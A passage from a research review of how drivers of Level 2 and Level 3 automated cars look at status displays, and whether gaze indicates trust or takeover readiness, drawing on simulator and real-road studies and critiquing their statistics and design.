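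The median reaction time was 2.14 seconds after the capability briefing, 2.77 after the limitation briefing and 2.72 after the basic one. At 80 km/h, the car covers 14 metres in the 0.63 seconds between the fastest and slowest medians. Only the difference between the capability and limitation groups was statistically significant (p = .015). The gap between the capability and basic groups was almost as wide, but reaction times in the basic group varied more, and one driver took 22.9 seconds. The experiment was too small to show whether the capability and basic briefings work equally well.

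Some of the difference may come from who was in each group. Drivers in the capability group were on average seven years younger than those in the limitation group and drove about half as far in a year. Even with random assignment, groups of 15 and 20 can still differ by chance. There is also a small reporting discrepancy, as the results list 21 reaction times for the limitation group, which had 20 members.

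### Two scanning indices and an exploratory result

The team expected the limitation briefing to make drivers scan the road and mirrors in a more orderly way. It measured this using gaze-transition probabilities, following the method in *Supervisory Gaze Behaviour Under Different Automation Durations in Level 2 Driving* (Chouchane, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

The first index, Recovery to Road Center (RRC), adds up three of these probabilities:

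RRC = *p*(rear-view mirror→road) + *p*(right mirror→road) + *p*(left mirror→road)

If a driver looks back at the road after 90% of glances at the rear-view mirror and after every glance at either side mirror, the score is 0.9 + 1 + 1 = 2.9, out of a maximum of 3. A driver with a low score tends to look from a mirror to something else, such as another mirror, the scenery or the display.

The Structured Scanning Index (SSI) combines this with looking time:

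SSI = *z*(RRC) + *z*(time on road centre) − *z*(time on left and right periphery)

Here *z* is how many standard deviations a driver is above or below average. A driver one standard deviation above average on RRC, average in road time and half a standard deviation below average in peripheral time would score 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5.

Neither index differed significantly between the briefings. It is also unclear from the published figures how the team calculated RRC. In the capability group, the probability of returning to the road from the rear-view mirror averaged 0.36. The other two probabilities can be at most 1 each, so the sum of the three should not be much above 2.36, but the reported average is 2.56. The sum includes a few more drivers than the single probability (47 overall instead of 42), but that difference seems too small to explain the discrepancy.

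Another limitation is that the team analysed only 24 seconds of gaze per driver, from 15 seconds before another car began to cut in until five seconds after it had finished. This window covered less than 3% of the drive and ended about three minutes before the emergency. Many drivers look in each mirror only once or twice in 24 seconds, and a probability based on one look can only be 0 or 1. The window suits a study of how people react to a cut-in, but it provides little evidence about routine checks of the status display, which are more likely on the quiet stretches that the analysis left out.

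After the capability briefing, drivers looked at the displays in the cluster and centre console for longer in total, and for longer at a time, than after either of the other briefings. This result matters most for status displays, but it was exploratory, as the researchers had preregistered RRC and SSI as their key measures. The drivers did not obviously neglect the road, spending 11.2 of the 24 seconds looking at the road centre, compared with 11.7 and 11.8 in the other groups.

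The team corrected these exploratory results for the number of tests, which left p-values of .036 for total time and .032 for average glance duration. The correction appears to cover the nine gaze areas separately for each measure. Correcting for all nine areas and three measures at once would give p-values of roughly .055 for both, assuming that no other area produced a stronger result. The finding does not yet firmly establish an effect of briefings, but it is a good reason to run a second experiment with display looks as the main measure.

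The capability group looked at the display longer and took over faster than the limitation group, but this does not show that looking longer made drivers faster. The team does not report whether the two were correlated across individual drivers. It does report correlations between takeover time and the two scanning indices, and both were close to zero (0.09 and 0.11). These results give little support to Chouchane and colleagues' suggestion that gaze transitions could help indicate takeover readiness. A different set of glances, or a window closer to the takeover, might predict takeover time better.

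The experiment also offers weak evidence that growing trust reduces attention. Drivers whose trust rose more said afterwards that their minds had wandered more (a correlation of 0.30), and drivers whose minds wandered more scored lower on the scanning indices (−0.33 and −0.36). The researchers see this as a sign that growing trust goes with less monitoring. But they don't report the direct correlation between rising trust and SSI, and the other correlations would allow it to be anywhere between about −1 and +0.78.

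### What familiarity does to display looks

Drivers may also look at the display less because they have learned to use it. In *Using Glance Behaviour to Inform the Design of Adaptive HMI* (Ulahannan, Thompson and colleagues, 2021), 27 people new to automated cars supervised a simulated Level 2 car for three drives a day on three consecutive days. A tablet beside the steering wheel showed nine icons in a grid, including the automation mode, a written explanation of what the car was doing, and the hazards and road signs it had detected. Eye-tracking glasses counted fixations on each icon.

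Participants looked at the tablet 3.45% of the time, or about two seconds per minute. That would total 52 seconds in a 25-minute drive, so the 35 seconds of messages in Munich are substantial by comparison.

The average number of fixations per drive changed quite differently from icon to icon.

| Icon | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation mode | 16.7 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| Road signs | 17.2 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
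| Explanation of the car's actions | 13.9 | 9.8 | 12.4 |
| Hazards detected | 12.3 | 11.4 | 10.6 |

Looks at the mode icon fell by almost half, with most of the drop occurring overnight between the first and second days. Looks at the hazard icon fell by only 14%, a change that was not statistically significant. Warnings and handovers in the later drives interrupted the routine driving on which the count is based. This may explain some of the decline, but it should have affected all icons alike. The pattern fits the expectancy term in SEEV, since the mode almost never changed while the hazards changed constantly. Growing trust might be expected to make drivers less interested in checking the car in general, but that should have reduced looks at both icons.

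Fixations on all nine icons combined fell by 31% between the first and third days. That total does not show how the change differed between icons, and a researcher who had only the total could easily have attributed the fall to trust. Ulahannan and colleagues did not measure trust, so they cannot rule it out, but it would have to be a kind of trust that applied to the mode icon and hardly to the hazards.

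The familiar drivers soon looked back at the display when it showed a takeover message. In one drive, when a message gave them two minutes' notice that they would have to take over because of roadworks, fixations on the written explanation rose from 2.4 per minute to 22. When the car instead asked for an immediate takeover, they rose to only 7, and looks at the mode icon fell by 47%. Drivers reread the message when they had two minutes to spare, but had more urgent things to do in an emergency. A few takeover messages can therefore change how often drivers look at the display far more than three days of experience can, and the size of the change depends on how much time the message allows.

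Forster, Hergeth and colleagues studied a more active kind of learning in *Learning and Development of Mental Models During Interactions with Driving Automation*. Fifty-two BMW employees switched a simulated car between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3, repeating each change of mode five times. The team counted how often participants' gaze moved between the road, the instrument cluster, the buttons and a secondary task, from the instruction to change mode until the car had stayed in the right mode for five seconds.

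The counts followed a power law of learning,

*P*(*N*) = *a* + *b*·*N*^(−*c*)

where *N* is the number of the attempt, *a* is the level at which learning ends, *b* is how far above this level a beginner starts, and *c* is how quickly the difference disappears. For the change from manual driving to Level 2, the fitted values were 10.41, 33.71 and 4.805. The first attempt should thus take 10.41 + 33.71 = 44 gaze switches. On the second, the learning part shrinks to 33.71/2^4.805 = 1.2, and the total drops to about 12. The fitted curves give these values for all four changes:

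| Change of mode | First attempt | Second attempt | Fifth attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual to Level 2 | 44 | 12 | 10 |
| Manual to Level 3 | 43 | 27 | 24 |
| Level 2 to Level 3 | 31 | 23 | 22 |
| Level 3 to Level 2 | 32 | 17 | 10 |

The curves fit the averages almost perfectly, but each has three adjustable numbers and only five points to match, which makes the close fit less impressive. The final levels may be higher for Level 3 because it was not available until ten seconds after the instruction, which gave drivers more time to look around, whatever their skill. Forster and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for the time each change took. A driver who finds the right button in four seconds instead of 15 will make fewer eye movements even when looking around at the same rate.

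The counts also combine all four areas, so they do not show how much of the decline was in glances at the cluster. But the early decline can be steep, so in a study with only one or two drives, much of the change in gaze may come from people learning the controls.

Participants learned to look efficiently sooner than they learned how the automation worked. In three of the four changes, their gaze had almost settled by the second attempt, but their answers about how Level 2 and Level 3 differ kept improving until the fifth. After four rounds, they were only beginning to understand that the car's position in its lane affected whether Level 3 would start. Drivers may therefore look as efficiently as experts while still having only a basic understanding of what the car can do.

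### Looks can change while trust stays the same

Together, the four studies give good reason to think that how drivers look at a status display can change without a change in their trust. The most direct evidence is the Japanese experiment, where a briefing changed how long people looked at the displays but made no detectable difference to their trust ratings. Its groups were small, so it could have missed a moderate difference in trust, though there is no sign of one. In the last rating before the gaze recording, taken after the practice drive, the capability and limitation groups differed by 2.3 points out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 points either way.

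The two familiarity studies suggest that learning also plays a part. Drivers looked at the display less as they learned the controls, and looked again when a message appeared. Neither study measured trust, so it may have changed too. The Munich result is harder to interpret. Across both groups, trust before the drive rose by 0.72 standard deviations between the first and fifth drives, while cluster share fell by 0.54. This pattern is consistent with both Hergeth's simulator study and the learning curves, so either trust or learning could explain it.

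Among the Japanese drivers, a car that interpreted long looks at the display as distrust would have flagged the capability group, even though that group's trust ratings were much like everyone else's. It might then have tried to reassure the drivers who went on to take over fastest.

The link between looking at the status display and readiness is more promising but just as indirect. In both the Munich and Japanese experiments, the group that looked more at the display also took over sooner than a comparison group. But these groups had also learned something about the car, one through 20 handovers and the other through an explanation of its cameras. Knowing more about a system could make its display more meaningful and its failures less surprising, which would explain both the extra looks and the faster takeovers without either causing the other.

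Randomly assigning drivers to four groups could separate these possibilities. Two groups would meet system limits, one with takeover requests shown in the instrument cluster and the other with spoken requests only. A third would practise taking over on instruction without meeting any limits, and a fourth would do neither. If spoken requests speeded up reactions to a silent failure as much as displayed ones did, but left the share of gaze on the cluster unchanged, then something other than looking at the cluster would be preparing drivers. If practice alone had the same effect, then meeting limits would help only by giving drivers practice in taking over.

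## Experiments that change what the display shows

If changing only the display makes drivers of the same car look at it more, the number of looks partly reflects the display's design. Researchers have changed displays in several ways, such as adding warnings about the automation's limits and regrouping the functions that a driver switches on.

### Showing the automation's limits

Monsaingeon and colleagues randomly assigned 40 people aged 39 to 65 to one of two interfaces in their Level 2 simulator. One was the basic instrument cluster, which changed silently when lane centring dropped out. The other, a multimodal interface, added the cloud indicator and its messages, played two descending notes when lane centring dropped out and three when cruise control stopped too, and jerked the steering wheel at each drop-out.

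Participants drove once a week for three weeks, and the team compared a 30-minute drive in the first session with one in the last. Each drive had 20 events, five each of bends, traffic jams, worn lane markings and fog. The automation handled 16 of them and reached its limits in the other four, one of each kind.

| Event | Cluster share before the drop-out, basic | Cluster share before the drop-out, multimodal | Driving afterwards |
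|---|---|---|---|
| Bend | 2% | 10% | No significant difference |
| Worn markings | 5% | 13% | No significant difference |
| Traffic jam | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Fog | No significant difference | No significant difference | Significant, but the direction is unclear |

The extra looks came before the drop-out, so the indicator and its message probably prompted them, not the notes and jerks that followed. The extra looks did not decrease significantly between the first and last drives. But drivers varied a lot. In bends, the multimodal group's average was 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so a few people must have looked at the cluster a lot and many hardly at all.

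The multimodal and basic groups never differed in both gaze and driving in the same kind of event. The driving result for fog is doubtful. Monsaingeon and colleagues write that the multimodal group kept closer to the lane centre, but they report average distances from the centre of 0.43 metres for that group and 0.29 metres for the basic group, which would mean the opposite.

Trust rose by a median of one point on a ten-point scale in the multimodal group and by zero in the basic group, a significant difference. The multimodal group also looked at the cluster five times as much before bends, so interpreting frequent looks as distrust would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

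*An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies of other indicators of this kind. Gesturing smiley faces raised trust in one study, while a row of seven bars lowered it in the other. The researchers who tested the bars argued that the lower trust was better calibrated.

Continuous information may also help with takeovers. *Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019), a simulator study, compared a continuous display of the automation's reliability with a simple takeover request six seconds before a failure. Both were better than no display. When outside cues made the failure predictable, drivers appeared to take over sooner and more smoothly with the reliability display. A display this useful should attract more looks, which would be a sign that drivers are using it well.

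### Uncertainty bars beside a video

Gerber's team had 215 participants sit through a 14-minute filmed drive as drivers of a Level 3 car. The participants watched short documentaries on a simulated head-up display, which puts images in the driver's view of the road. Eighteen experts had watched the same film and rated from moment to moment how unstable or complex the situation was, and the team used their average rating as the car's "uncertainty".

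A baseline group saw only the video. The display group saw the video with bars beside it that grew and turned from green through yellow to red as uncertainty rose. For the interruption group, the words "check environment" replaced the picture when uncertainty was high, while the sound continued. A combination group had both the bars and the interruptions.

| Group | Time spent looking at the video area | Part of that time with low or medium uncertainty |
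|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 473 s | 430 s |
| Display | 512 s | 465 s |
| Interruption | 376 s | 352 s |
| Combination | 355 s | 332 s |

Interruptions reduced the time drivers spent looking at the video area by 97 seconds, or about a fifth. The drop was still 78 seconds when periods without a picture were excluded (last column), so the missing picture does not fully explain it. Drivers kept glancing up at the road at regular intervals after the video returned, which Gerber and colleagues call monitoring echoes.

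They also conclude that the bars made monitoring worse when nothing interrupted the video, but the evidence for this is weaker. The display group watched the video for 39 seconds longer than the baseline group, with a 95% confidence interval from 48 seconds less to 126 seconds more. With interruptions, the group with the bars watched for 22 seconds less than the group without them. The two effects differ by about 60 seconds, with a standard error of about 47, so chance could easily explain the apparent reversal.

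The rest of the evidence comes from animated heatmaps of where each group looked. The lead researcher watched them repeatedly and noticed that the display group was late to look at a pedestrian who seemed about to cross. The heatmaps also showed each group's display, so the researcher knew which group was which when making this judgement.

If the effect is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Gerber and colleagues suggest that people absorbed in a video are bad at deciding for themselves when to stop watching. Drivers may also have taken green bars to mean that they could safely keep watching. The team counted looks at the video but not at the bars, which drivers could see from the corner of their eye. A status display could therefore change where people look even if they never look straight at it.

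The experiment measured neither trust nor takeovers. Participants pressed a button whenever they noticed certain roadside signs, and the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or speed. The paper reports identical test statistics for the two measures, so one of the values is probably a misprint.

An earlier experiment, *Self-Interruptions of Non-Driving Related Tasks in Automated Vehicles* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2020), compared a phone with a head-up display for the secondary task. According to the 2024 paper, the head-up display may have safety benefits. A driver watching a video on the windshield can see the road with a small eye movement, without having to look up and refocus as she would from a phone in her lap.

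However, the eye tracker in the 2024 simulator could not distinguish looks at the video from looks at the road behind it, a problem that also arises with status displays on the windshield. If a study counted every look at the windshield as a look at the road, a driver watching a film on a head-up display would be recorded as watching the road, while one watching the same film for the same time on a phone would be recorded as looking away.

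### Spoken messages

Spoken information about the drive can change where drivers look. In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) varied only the spoken messages in a simulated car. Thirty people each made three ten-minute motorway drives while searching for letters on a touchscreen, with cash prizes for the best scores. The car could steer and hold its speed but could not drive around a stopped vehicle, so the driver had to take over.

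In one drive the car gave no messages. In another it announced "Stopped vehicle ahead", and in a third it followed this with either "No action needed" or "Take control now".

| Measure | No message | Status only | Status and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Share of time looking at the road | 18% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Switches between road and elsewhere, per second | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
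| Time from the vehicle's appearance to takeover | 9.1 s | 8.0 s | 9.9 s |
| Distance to the vehicle at the lane change | 97 m | 130 m | 85 m |

Both kinds of message raised trust and cut the time drivers spent looking at the road by about a third, but neither significantly changed the rate of switching. These "road" figures include looks at the status display, because the car's speed and mode appeared on a head-up display over the driving scene. The results therefore can't show whether drivers checked the mode more or less often.

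The drop in monitoring may be due to higher trust or to the messages themselves. A driver who knows that the car will alert him to stopped vehicles has less need to look for them, regardless of how much he trusts its steering.

The takeover times suggest that drivers relied on the advice. "Take control now" came about nine seconds after the stopped vehicle appeared, and drivers took over at 9.9 seconds on average. In the drive without advice, the status message came at about the same time, but drivers took over at 8.0 seconds on average, so many must have acted before hearing it. Self-reported trust did not differ significantly between the two drives.

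Waiting for advice also left less room for mistakes. At 70 mph, the car covers 85 metres in 2.7 seconds and 130 metres in 4.2 seconds.

### Black-box, standard and enhanced displays

*From Black Box to Transparency* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested three amounts of visual information on 29 people. Each person made three simulated city drives of about three minutes. The "black box" version showed only the road. The standard version added speed and navigation on a centre screen. The enhanced version also drew the car's planned path on the windshield and filled the centre screen with sensor data, such as camera views and laser point clouds.

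The number of glances did not differ significantly between the versions. People spent less total time fixating with the enhanced display than with the standard one, and their pupils were smaller. Li and colleagues interpret the smaller pupils as a sign of lower mental effort, but pupils also shrink in brighter light, and a screen full of sensor images may well be brighter than one showing a speed reading.

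The published results do not separate looks at the centre screen from looks at the road. The drives were also short, so much of the gaze may reflect curiosity about a new picture.

The paper reports that the enhanced display increased "functional trust", but bases this claim on four questionnaire items about usefulness and ease of use. Even the usefulness result is unclear, because the results section gives averages of 4.3 out of 5 for the standard display, 3.6 for the enhanced one and 3.1 for the black box, whereas the discussion ranks the enhanced display highest.

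Drivers' use of the brake pedal did not differ significantly either. About 38% of the 29 participants intervened at least once with the black-box and standard versions, compared with 28% with the enhanced one, a difference of only three people. The experiment provides little evidence that adding visual detail changes trust or readiness.

### How the car groups its functions

Drivers may also check more because they have more to keep track of. *Eyes Off the Road* (Thondaiman, Omidokun and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study of 36 drivers, compared three versions of a Level 2 car with the same capabilities. The versions differed only in how the car grouped its functions and how it told drivers who was in control. In the modular version, drivers switched on each function separately. The integrated version put all the functions under one control logic and changed mode according to the situation.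 The hybrid version combined the functions that control speed and distance but kept steering separate.

Drivers of the modular version spent significantly more time checking the status on the head-up display. Drivers of the hybrid version had a steadier gaze, focused more on the road, and did less unnecessary checking of the interface. The car had the same capabilities in both versions, so they cannot explain the difference.

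The number of possible states may explain part of the difference. Three functions that can each be on or off have eight combinations, while two have four, and a driver with more combinations to remember has more reason to check which one is active. But this explanation would favour the integrated version, which has a single control logic, whereas the hybrid stood out for road-focused gaze. Perhaps drivers remember a mode they chose themselves more easily than one the car selected.

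Drivers of the modular car may have looked about as often as they should by Moray's standard of optimal checking, in which case the design is at fault.

### Looking without understanding

A driver can look at the right symbol and still not know what it means. In *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation*, Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020) showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class. Half saw a simple instrument cluster and half a complex one. Half of all participants received a short introduction to the symbols beforehand. After each video, the researchers asked what the automation had been doing.

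The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, carried out the study. Its *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) describes the symbols. A steering-wheel symbol was green while lane centring was steering and grey when road conditions had made it inactive, sometimes flashing yellow briefly in between. A car symbol was green when the cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead and grey when it had not.

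Almost everyone could tell when the cruise control had changed the car's speed or detected a vehicle. Most people, trained or not, struggled to tell when it had not yet detected a vehicle that was out of range. Most untrained viewers also failed to recognise that lane centring was inactive. Many trained viewers recognised this but often could not explain why it was inactive.

These viewers weren't supervising a car or distracted by a phone, and they soon knew what kind of question to expect. Drivers on a busy road would probably read the symbols less accurately, although they might feel the steering change, which a video cannot convey. A long look at the grey steering wheel symbol would count as good monitoring in eye-tracking data even if the driver thought the car was still steering.

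Training made the lane-centring display more usable, but the simple layout did not. People were more accurate when they used the correct symbols, so some of the errors came from looking at the wrong part of the display. Gaze data would not reveal these errors if the whole cluster were treated as a single area of interest.

Understanding the display may not make a driver drive better. Monsaingeon and colleagues asked participants whether the automation could work in any type of bend. The multimodal group averaged 6.2 and the basic group 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores meant a more accurate answer. But the multimodal group kept no closer to the lane centre than the basic group when lane centring dropped out in a bend.

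### Why a glance rate does not carry over

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate trust from the cluster share and finds that, on one display, the two are related by a straight line:

cluster share = *a* + *b* × trust

Here *a* sets the general level of looking, and *b* is how much the share changes with each point of trust. Turning the formula round gives an estimate for a new driver:

trust = (cluster share − *a*) / *b*

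Both *a* and *b* are specific to the display and situation in which the researcher measured them. For example, Monsaingeon and colleagues found a 2% cluster share with the basic cluster before bends. If that share corresponded to a trust of 7 out of 10, and each one-point drop in trust added one percentage point to the share (both assumptions are invented), *a* would be 9 and *b* would be −1. With these values, the average driver with the multimodal cluster, who had a share of 10%, would get an estimated trust of −1, which is below the bottom of the scale.

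A new average for the new display would correct *a*, but the slope *b* may also change, and could reverse on an informative display like Cai's tablet. To recalibrate the estimate, researchers need trust ratings and gaze data from the same drivers using the new display, and enough drivers to measure the slope.

Researchers also need to correct for the display separately for each kind of event. The multimodal cluster attracted extra looks in only two of the four kinds, so a single correction would be wrong for at least two of them.

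Comparing each driver's gaze with their own earlier gaze on the same display avoids part of the problem, because the general level *a* is the same. This does not help if a software update has moved the symbols or added a message. A car that uses gaze to decide when to warn the driver would need new thresholds after such an update, even if neither the driver nor the automation had changed.

### Fewer needless checks without hidden mode changes

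A driver has less need to check the display if the car reliably alerts her when the mode changes. If a sound makes her notice 96% of lane-centring drop-outs at once, the rate of drop-outs she could miss falls to a twenty-fifth of what it was. In the simple checking model, the best interval between checks then becomes five times as long, for example 100 seconds instead of 20.

Monsaingeon's multimodal interface had such sounds, but its indicator also attracted extra looks, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the sounds. IIHS notes that drivers often find audible alerts annoying, so it seems sensible to reserve them for changes that require the driver to act, such as by steering, and to leave routine speed changes silent.

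One option, based on the hybrid design, is to combine the speed and distance functions and show steering separately. Drivers would then have fewer states to remember but could still see who is steering. The steering symbol should also change in more than colour, because many viewers misread the grey steering wheel. A short instruction such as "Steer now" would let the driver know what to do as well as what has happened.

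Drivers also need time to read a message. In Monsaingeon's simulator, the cluster showed information about the limit for 20 seconds before bends but for only three seconds before worn markings or fog. The multimodal group understood the limits better than the basic group in bends, but not in the other two conditions. When there is too little time to read, a sound or a jerk of the wheel is a better choice than more text.

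In a Level 3 car, briefly interrupting the driver's video may work better than adding another display beside it. In Gerber's study, drivers looked up more after interruptions and did not rate the system as less usable. But the interruption has to direct drivers to the road, or they may just read the message and wait for the video to resume.

SEEV predicts that keeping the display still while nothing important changes should also reduce looks. Designers could take this too far by removing the mode symbol, which would reduce looks at it to zero but leave drivers unsure which mode is active. A useful test would therefore count looks during normal driving and then ask drivers, just after lane centring has dropped out, who is steering.

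## Observations of drivers on real roads

Drivers in a simulator know they cannot be hurt if they fail to notice that the automation has switched off, so they may check the status display more or less than they would in traffic. Recordings from real roads avoid this problem, but researchers have little control over what happens and often have no record of what the driver was thinking.

### When Super Cruise stops steering

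Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) lent 14 Boston-area drivers a Cadillac CT6 for a month each. The car had Super Cruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways while a camera checks that they are facing the road. Over 5,514 miles with the system active, it issued 265 takeover requests, about one every 21 miles. Triggers included roadworks, system faults, and drivers accelerating beyond what the cruise control could brake for.

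*Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, a conference paper by Gershon, Mehler and Reimer on the same drives, gives more detail on the 187 requests with usable video in which the system had been active for at least ten seconds. After 89% of them, only the automated steering stopped and cruise control kept working, so drivers had reason to wonder what the car was still doing.

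| Measure | Before the request | After the request |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze on the road (within 5 s) | 83% | 68% |
| Gaze on the instrument cluster (within 5 s) | 8% | 27% |
| Gaze on the lap or centre screen (within 5 s) | 5% | 2% |
| Average look at the cluster (within 10 s) | 0.71 s | 0.84 s |
| Long looks at the road, 85th percentile (within 10 s) | 6.63 s | 1.77 s |
| Moves from the cluster to the road, all events (within 10 s) | 156 | 503 |

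Drivers broke up their long looks at the road with many short looks down at the display, and they largely stopped looking at phones and the centre screen. The median look at the road shortened from 2.02 to 1.45 seconds, but that change was not statistically significant.

Moves in the other direction, from the road to the cluster, rose by only 57%, from 262 to 412, but this probably understates the change. Drivers who look down nearly always look back up at the road, so the counts in the two directions should roughly match. They do over the whole 20 seconds (674 and 659), but not in either half. This is probably because about 100 looks prompted by the request were counted as "before", perhaps because the preceding look at the road had started before the request. If so, the moves back to the road are the better guide, and they suggest about five looks at the cluster per minute before a request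 and 16 per minute after it.

Drivers took an average of 2.4 seconds to resume steering when they had both hands off the wheel, and 1.8 seconds when they had at least one hand on it. At 70 mph, the car covers 19 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds, but Super Cruise keeps steering until the driver does, so the car was not drifting. Drivers chose when to let go of the wheel, perhaps on easier stretches of road, so hand position alone may not explain the difference.

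As in Gothenburg, drivers' hand positions settled much sooner than their gaze. The share of drivers with a hand on the wheel levelled off after 1.5 seconds, while gaze began to return to the road only after 6.1 seconds.

Gershon and colleagues interpret the looks at the cluster as drivers searching for the reason for the request or the state of the system. Drivers who trust the car need this information as much as those who don't, so these looks are weak evidence about trust. A spontaneous check has no such prompt, so the driver's own doubts can influence it more. Studies of trust should therefore analyse the two kinds of look separately.

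Even in the ten seconds before a takeover request, road conditions may prompt some glances at the status display. For example, a driver who sees cones ahead may look down because she expects a request. Uneventful driving far from any request would be a better source of spontaneous checks, but the team coded gaze only around the requests.

Looks prompted by a request probably add little to the overall share of time a Super Cruise driver spends looking at the instrument cluster. The rise from 8% to 27% is only about one extra second of looking in the five seconds after a request, and at 65 mph the requests were about 19 minutes apart. In a simulator with a request every few minutes, these looks make up far more of the total.

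### Free to look away in Gothenburg

Pipkorn and colleagues studied participants in Gothenburg who did not have to supervise the car, and found that they looked at the road less when it was automated. The median share of gaze on the road was 75.4% in manual driving and 41.2% in automated driving. Most of the gaze that left the road went to phones, reading matter and the centre screen, not to the status display.

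Drivers also looked away from the road for much longer at a time during automated driving. In manual driving, 98% of looks away lasted two seconds or less, and the longest lasted 3.6 seconds. In automated driving, 62% lasted two seconds or less, 7% lasted more than 20 seconds, and one lasted about five minutes, nearly the whole automated stretch.

Some participants looked away from the road almost all the time, while others mostly watched it. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest trust and motion sickness as possible reasons. Passengers who feel ill when reading will look out of the window even if they trust the driver, and the same may be true of people in automated cars.

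Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023), in *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, report that after 72% of takeover requests, drivers looked at the cluster display before they moved their hands to the wheel or a foot to the pedal. The earlier paper's counts imply that after about one request in five, drivers did not look at the display within six seconds. They may have recognised the tone. If so, looks at the display should become rarer as people learn what the tone means, but an hour with four requests was too short to show this. The median share of gaze on the road in the six seconds after a request stayed at about 35% from the first request to the last.

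In Boston, drivers still directed 68% of their gaze at the road in the five seconds after a request. They were already supervising the car and only had to steer, whereas the Gothenburg participants had to put down what they were doing and press two buttons while the instrument cluster showed a countdown. How much drivers look at the display after a request depends heavily on what they have to do and where the message appears.

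The Gothenburg results may not carry over to production Level 3 cars. Participants could see the head and shoulders of the person in the back seat, and the team had told them that this person would step in if the automation failed. They may have looked away for minutes at a time because they trusted that person rather than the automation.

### Change over several weeks

Neither study analysed how gaze changed over weeks of use. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, gave 30 people who were new to automation one of five Level 2 cars and filmed their commutes for six to eight weeks. The drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time. Over the weeks, they triggered more warnings, did more things unrelated to driving, and said they felt more comfortable without monitoring the automation closely.

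An increase in warnings does not necessarily mean that drivers looked at the road less. In four of the five cars, too little force on the steering wheel triggered the warnings, so a driver with a light grip could set one off while watching the traffic. The team also measured the mental effort of driving in short test drives before and after the commuting period. After six weeks of practice, effort with the automation on had fallen on the easier road. The team interprets this as drivers paying less attention.

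The project's most useful feature was a weekly control day, when the researchers told each driver not to use the automation. The AAA Foundation (2023), the American road-safety organisation that published the research, calls this design a hybrid naturalistic study. Drivers did about as many distracting activities on control days as they did with the automation on. They did fewer when they had chosen to drive manually, probably because people switch the automation off in heavy traffic or bad weather, when they also put their phones down. Without the control days, the whole difference between automated and manual driving would have looked like an effect of the automation.

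Strayer and colleagues also surveyed the drivers about trust and were surprised to find that it did not appear to influence attention. The sample was so small that the study could have missed a moderate relationship, and the survey relied on drivers' own reports of their attention.

IIHS, the insurers' institute that ran the symbol study, has also tested how drivers' behaviour changes as they use automation. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent ten people a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. For *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues compared three groups totalling 29 drivers. The first group was the original ten, so the second paper adds 19 new drivers.

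The full report, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), gives the share of time drivers spent on distracting activities such as handling a phone, eating or grooming. Each cell below compares the first two weeks with the last two.

| Group | Distracted with Pilot Assist | Distracted in manual driving | Total hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% → 18.8% | 12.1% → 16.8% | 1.6 → 1.0 |
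| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% → 24.7% | 12.8% → 9.6% | 2.4 → 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% → 33.7% | 15.2% → 18.7% | 18.0 → 7.9 |

Groups A and B seem to have relaxed as they got used to the system, but the evidence is weak. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the last two weeks, and almost all of its distraction was about nine minutes of eating, grooming and similar activities. One or two meals could account for that time. Group B's use of phones and screens, however, fell from 6.7% to 1.3%.

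Group C was distracted from the start. These drivers drove more on motorways, had newer software, and received training that emphasised the system's benefits more than its limits. The trial can't show which of these differences mattered.

The first trial's headline figure is also reported inconsistently. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) now opens with a correction because the institute found errors in how analysts had coded the Volvo video. According to the corrected notice, drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. In *Rinse and repeat*, however, an odds ratio of 17 for these drivers compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in the last two weeks. The odds with Pilot Assist rose about tenfold over time, but drivers had both hands off only 6% of the time.

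However, the *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, found that although drivers did other things at the wheel, this was not related to whether they were using the automation. The study covered 120 drivers and 70,384 miles with both steering and speed automated, while Reagan's 29 drivers covered only about 2,000 miles with Pilot Assist. Together with the control days in the commuting study, this finding makes it doubtful that Level 2 automation generally causes distraction, although it may well do so for some drivers and systems.

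None of these results covers looks at the status display. Reagan's analysts recorded activities and hand position, so they counted drivers as distracted if they ate while watching the road, but not if they stared at the instrument cluster.

Attention reminders could give distracted drivers a reason to check the display. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. If the car detected too little force on the wheel, it showed a grey icon and a flashing blue light on the central screen, then escalated to louder alarms if the driver did not respond. Between the first and fourth weeks, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% while escalations fell by 64%. A driver who wants to keep texting has to spot the icon quickly and may therefore glance at the screen often, which would look like careful monitoring.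 IIHS does not report these glances separately, so it is unknown whether drivers did this.

### Gaze and reported trust on closed tracks

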